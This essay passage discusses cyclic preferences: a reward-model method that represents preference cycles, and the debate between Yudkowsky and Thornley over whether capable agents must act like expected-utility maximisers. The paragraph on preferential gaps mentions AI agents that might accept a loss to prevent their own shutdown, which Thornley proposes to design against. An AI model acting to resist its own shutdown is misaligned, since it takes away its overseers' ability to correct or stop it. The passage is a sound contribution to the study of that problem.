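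Suppose three responses have equal rewards, and their lists are points 120 degrees apart on a circle. With the simplest choice of W, the second part is the sine of the angle from one point to the other. Each response then has an advantage of 0.87 over the next and beats it about 70 per cent of the time, so the three form a cycle.

The ordinary rewards are still necessary. The three points balance around the centre of the circle, so any fourth response's cyclic advantages over them add up to zero, and it cannot beat all three through the cyclic part alone. If its reward is 2 higher than theirs, it beats each of them wherever it is on the circle. An earlier model used only the cyclic form, and Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed list length, there are cycles for which this model cannot represent a response that beats every member.

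They report small gains in prediction, such as 1.23 per cent on one benchmark with a small language model. The cycles in this work are patterns in human judgements, often pooled from people who disagree. Training on these judgements does not by itself give the language model cyclic preferences. The training method is designed to find a mix of responses that no other mix would beat more than half the time. Such a mix exists even when no single response is best.

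### Whether capable agents will lose their cycles

The finding that more capable models cycle less fits a prediction some writers on AI had made from theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes give up things it wants for nothing, as when it pays for a cycle of trades that returns it to where it started. He also argued that enough pressure to perform well would remove any such waste that people could detect, so a sufficiently capable agent would look to us like one that maximises expected utility.

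The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes this. The theorems people usually cite, such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, assume preferences that are complete and transitive and meet some further conditions. They prove that a utility function can represent such preferences, but not that an agent with other preferences will lose anything. Showing that requires a money-pump argument and all its premises.

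Thornley's main counterexample is an agent with preferential gaps that never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. It can avoid paying for nothing, as the person with the apple and the orange can. Thornley has proposed deliberately giving artificial agents certain gaps so that they would not accept a loss to prevent their own shutdown. That proposal would fail if pressure to perform well removed all gaps.

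Cycles are a harder case for Thornley's side, because the same rule can require an agent with cyclic preferences to choose against those preferences. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger against cycles than against gaps, though it still depends on the money pump's assumptions about how the agent reasons.

An artificial agent might escape money pumps more easily than a person. Gustafsson doubted that merely making a plan could bind someone to it, but developers can build a rule into an agent's software. Pressure to avoid losses could then produce an agent that keeps its cyclic preferences but follows a rule that prevents the losses. The pumps show that an agent with cyclic preferences needs some protection, but not that the protection must be a transitive ranking, or that a ranking formed under this pressure would be a good one.

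The pressure against a cycle also depends on how much the agent loses from it. Training that rewards good results would do little to remove a cycle with only a cent at stake, or one that rarely appears. It might even encourage cycles in an agent whose decisions are noisy, since selective integration earned more in those conditions. By this reasoning, a capable agent's choices would agree with a ranking up to some small ε, but would not be perfectly transitive.

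However, small losses may add up faster for software than for people. Developers can run many copies of the same model, so someone who finds a cycle in one copy can exploit it in the others. They can also search for cycles by asking a model millions of questions, far more than a person would answer.

The experiments do not yet test Yudkowsky's explanation. Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues made models lose anything by cycling. More capable models may instead have fewer cycles because they make fewer slips and respond less to the order of the options. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, expose only one to trades in which cycling leads to losses, and compare their choices among options that neither had seen in training.
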